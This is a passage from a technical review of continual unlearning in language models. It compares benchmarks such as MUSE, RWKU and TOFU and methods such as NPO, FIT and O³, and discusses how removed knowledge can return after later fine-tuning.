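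MUSE enlarged the removal set in steps to 3.3 million tokens, and the models' knowledge of retained articles was worst at the largest size. That knowledge also tended to fall when MUSE split the same text into four parts and removed them one after another. MUSE measures removals in tokens rather than topics, so we can't convert these sizes into a number of concepts.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) repeated the sequence of four requests with SimNPO, a variant of NPO. The score for retained knowledge fell from 0.475 after the first request to 0.298 after the fourth. Adding a loss that separates the model's internal representations of removed and retained text almost stopped this decline, and the score fell only from 0.423 to 0.410. But removal then became less effective over the sequence, with the forgetting score falling from 0.839 to 0.604, whereas with plain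 SimNPO it rose from 0.556 to 1.

### RWKU: up to 50 famous people

RWKU is closer to the celebrity tests on image models. Jin and colleagues chose 200 famous people whom language models learned about in their original training, and wrote 13,131 questions and other prompts about them. Another 11,379 test whether the model keeps related knowledge. After unlearning Stephen King, for example, a model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

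The first experiment removed people one at a time from Llama 3 8B and averaged the results over 100 people. The scores measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's response.

| Method | Questions about the target | Sentences about the target with a gap to fill | Questions about related knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 76.4 | 85.9 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 31.6 | 39.1 | 73.6 |
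| NPO | 21.0 | 33.4 | 69.9 |
| Training to refuse | 13.4 | 72.7 | 45.6 |

Training the model to say it doesn't know mainly taught it not to answer, since it could still complete most of the sentences. This looks like the best removal method if the model is tested only with questions. The model also refused or failed many questions about related things.

Jin and colleagues then removed 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 people together. Gradient ascent started to ruin the model at 30, and NPO could no longer remove the targets while preserving other knowledge. Only refusal training remained stable. They report that it had no significant effect on related knowledge, which is surprising given the damage it did with single targets. However, a model's refusal to answer questions about people is weak evidence that it has forgotten them.

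### How one removal makes the next one worse

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence that removals interfere with one another. The researchers removed five groups of TOFU authors from a model in sequence, then removed each group from a fresh copy of the model, with a similar degree of forgetting. Each removal in the sequence did more damage than the same removal from a fresh copy, and the gap widened as the sequence went on.

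Part of the reason is that earlier removals had already weakened the model's knowledge of later targets, which makes gradient ascent push harder than necessary. The gradient of $\log p$ with respect to a token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is $1-p$, so the push grows from 0.1 to 0.9 as the token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

Wuerkaixi and colleagues' method first trains a copy of the model to know the target better, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. It sets a weaker goal when the model has already partly forgotten the target, and uses a changing mask to direct different unlearning requests to different weights, like the moving masks for image models. They report that the model kept over 95% of its usefulness.

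Xu and colleagues tested much longer sequences of up to 300 requests, on models of up to 14 billion parameters. When they applied plain gradient ascent to Llama 3 8B, accuracy on both removed and retained text fell rapidly within 25 requests. They attribute this to words that many requests share. Each removal makes those words a little less likely, until the model can hardly use them. CEASE fixes a similar problem in image models, where removing 100 celebrities disturbs the word "person" each time.

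Their method, FIT, skips text that repeats earlier requests, unless it contains something new such as another person's name. It also picks a gentler or harsher training method for each request and changes only the most relevant layers. After hundreds of requests, the model still did well on general knowledge and school mathematics. But the texts were synthetic, and the researchers had added them to the model by fine-tuning, so the test doesn't show that FIT could remove 300 famous people.

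Bounding the training also helps. In *Stable Forgetting* (2025), a small model's usefulness had dropped by 76% after it unlearned the second group of TOFU authors with ordinary LoRA training, but by only 2% with a bounded version. Two groups of authors can hardly have exhausted the model's capacity, so the training method must have caused most of that damage.

### One adapter with a detector for each request

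*On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces O³, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged. O³ trains one LoRA adapter for all requests and uses a separate detector for each request to set how strongly the adapter acts. It needs only the data to be removed, whereas most competing methods also need examples of what to preserve.

For each new request, training continues from the existing adapter. The model learns to give refusals or random answers to the unwanted questions. With $A_t$ and $B_t$ for the adapter's two matrices after request $t$, the training loss is

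$$L_t=L_{\mathrm{answer}}+0.1\,\|A_{t-1}^\top A_t\|^2 .$$

The second term pushes the new adapter's output directions to be perpendicular to the previous adapter's, so that the new removal doesn't disturb the old one. This makes sense if the old adapter stays in place, as in DyME, but O³ overwrites it. If $A_1=(1,0)^\top$ and $A_2=(0,1)^\top$, the second adapter can't change the output in the first direction, so overwriting the first adapter loses the change it made. The term also compares each adapter only with the one just before it, so a third could reuse the first one's directions.

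The term still helped in practice, perhaps because it is weak enough to let the adapter keep some of its old directions. With the term, the model correctly answered 14.0% of unseen questions from the removed material after unlearning four fields of science, compared with 18.1% without it. In another test, in which the model classifies users' requests, the term raised accuracy on retained categories from 21.8% to 97.0%.

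The detectors are versions of RoBERTa, a smaller language model. Each one compares a prompt with the removed data in two ways, by its distance from the data as a whole and by its similarity to the closest single example. It turns the result into a weight, and O³ applies the adapter with the largest weight from any detector:

$$h'=Wh+w(x)\,ABh,\qquad w(x)=\max_t w_t(x).$$

The formula for the weight has a problem. It is

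$$w_t=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(10\,(1-|p-p'|)\big),$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are probabilities that are equal for a prompt typical of the removed data and far apart for an unrelated one. Their difference can't exceed 1, so the bracket is never negative and the weight never drops below 0.5. As published, the adapter would always be at least half on. The working code probably does something else, because accuracy on real authors and general facts was almost identical to the original model's.

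Gao and colleagues used O³ to remove 10 TOFU authors in five requests of two authors each. The model answered 13.0% of questions about removed authors correctly after the first request and 17.0% after the fifth. Its accuracy on retained authors hardly changed, from 85.7% to 85.2%. With SOPO, which fine-tunes the whole model to refuse, accuracy on removed authors rose from 24.4% to 54.2%, and accuracy on retained authors fell from 84.2% to 75.2%. The paper doesn't report separate later scores for the first two authors removed, so we can't tell whether the model regained its knowledge of them. O³ was less effective at removing data from a task that involved classifying users' requests, where 40.6% of the answers on removed data were still correct after the third removal.

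### How O³ compares with adapters for image models

Like the switchable adapters for image models, O³ protects other knowledge by staying inactive when a prompt doesn't involve a target. Unlike DyME and SPM, it learns from examples when to switch on, so it can switch on for a question that never names the target. Once a detector fires, O³ applies the same adapter whichever unlearning request the prompt matches, whereas DyME applies only the adapter for the matching concept.

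The detector still has the most trouble with questions similar to the removed material. After the removal of 20 TOFU authors, given one question about a removed author and one about a general fact, it could tell which was which 99.2% of the time. This fell to 93.0% when the second question was about a retained author. Since any one of the detectors can switch the adapter on, their false alarms should add up here too.

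Computation also grows with the number of requests. Gao and colleagues report that O³ adds 5.6%, but that figure seems to cover only one detector. With 100 requests, the detectors would need about five times as much computation as the language model's pass over the prompt. Running them in parallel would reduce the delay but not the total computation.

O³'s adapter is as easy to remove as DyME's. Gao and colleagues argue that this is acceptable for companies that keep their models on their own servers, and suggest using cryptographic proofs to show that the company is using the adapter.

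### Removed knowledge can return

Changing the weights doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is gone either. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) removed news articles from a model, then fine-tuned it on general instructions to repair its ability to answer questions. The model's score on the removed articles rose from 40.2 to 58.1, although the new training data was probably unrelated to them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that about 24 training steps on similarly worded text could restore nearly all the removed information. Later fine-tuning also brought back removed celebrities in image models.

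Later removals can also let earlier targets return. *ICU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that also process images, measures this as "forgetting rebound". *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) used the benchmark for a sequence of 100 removal requests. Existing methods either damaged the retained knowledge or failed to keep earlier targets removed. One of them, MANU, seemed to forget well only because the whole model had deteriorated. The paper's method, which merges the separate removals, avoided both problems.

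### The comparison nobody has run

The tests on the two kinds of model differ in more than size.

| Test | Largest removal | Order | Where the knowledge came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 20 invented authors | together | added by fine-tuning |
| RWKU | 50 famous people | together | original training |
| FIT | 300 requests | one after another | added by fine-tuning |
| CEASE, image model | 100 celebrities | one after another | original training |
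| ETC, image model | 2,072 celebrities, styles and characters | together | original training |

Knowledge learned through brief fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge learned from thousands of documents, so FIT's 300 requests are not equivalent to 300 celebrities. No language-model test appears to approach the scale of ETC's 2,072 concepts.

Model size seems to be less of an obstacle, at least for removing a single topic. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) reduced a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from 53.0% to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while preserving its general knowledge. There is no similar result for removing hundreds of topics.

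RWKU contains enough people for a version of MACE's celebrity test, with 100 people to remove and 100 to preserve. Recent studies use far fewer. *RepSelect* (2026) removes ten of them together, and *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) removes ten one at a time, each from a fresh copy of the model.
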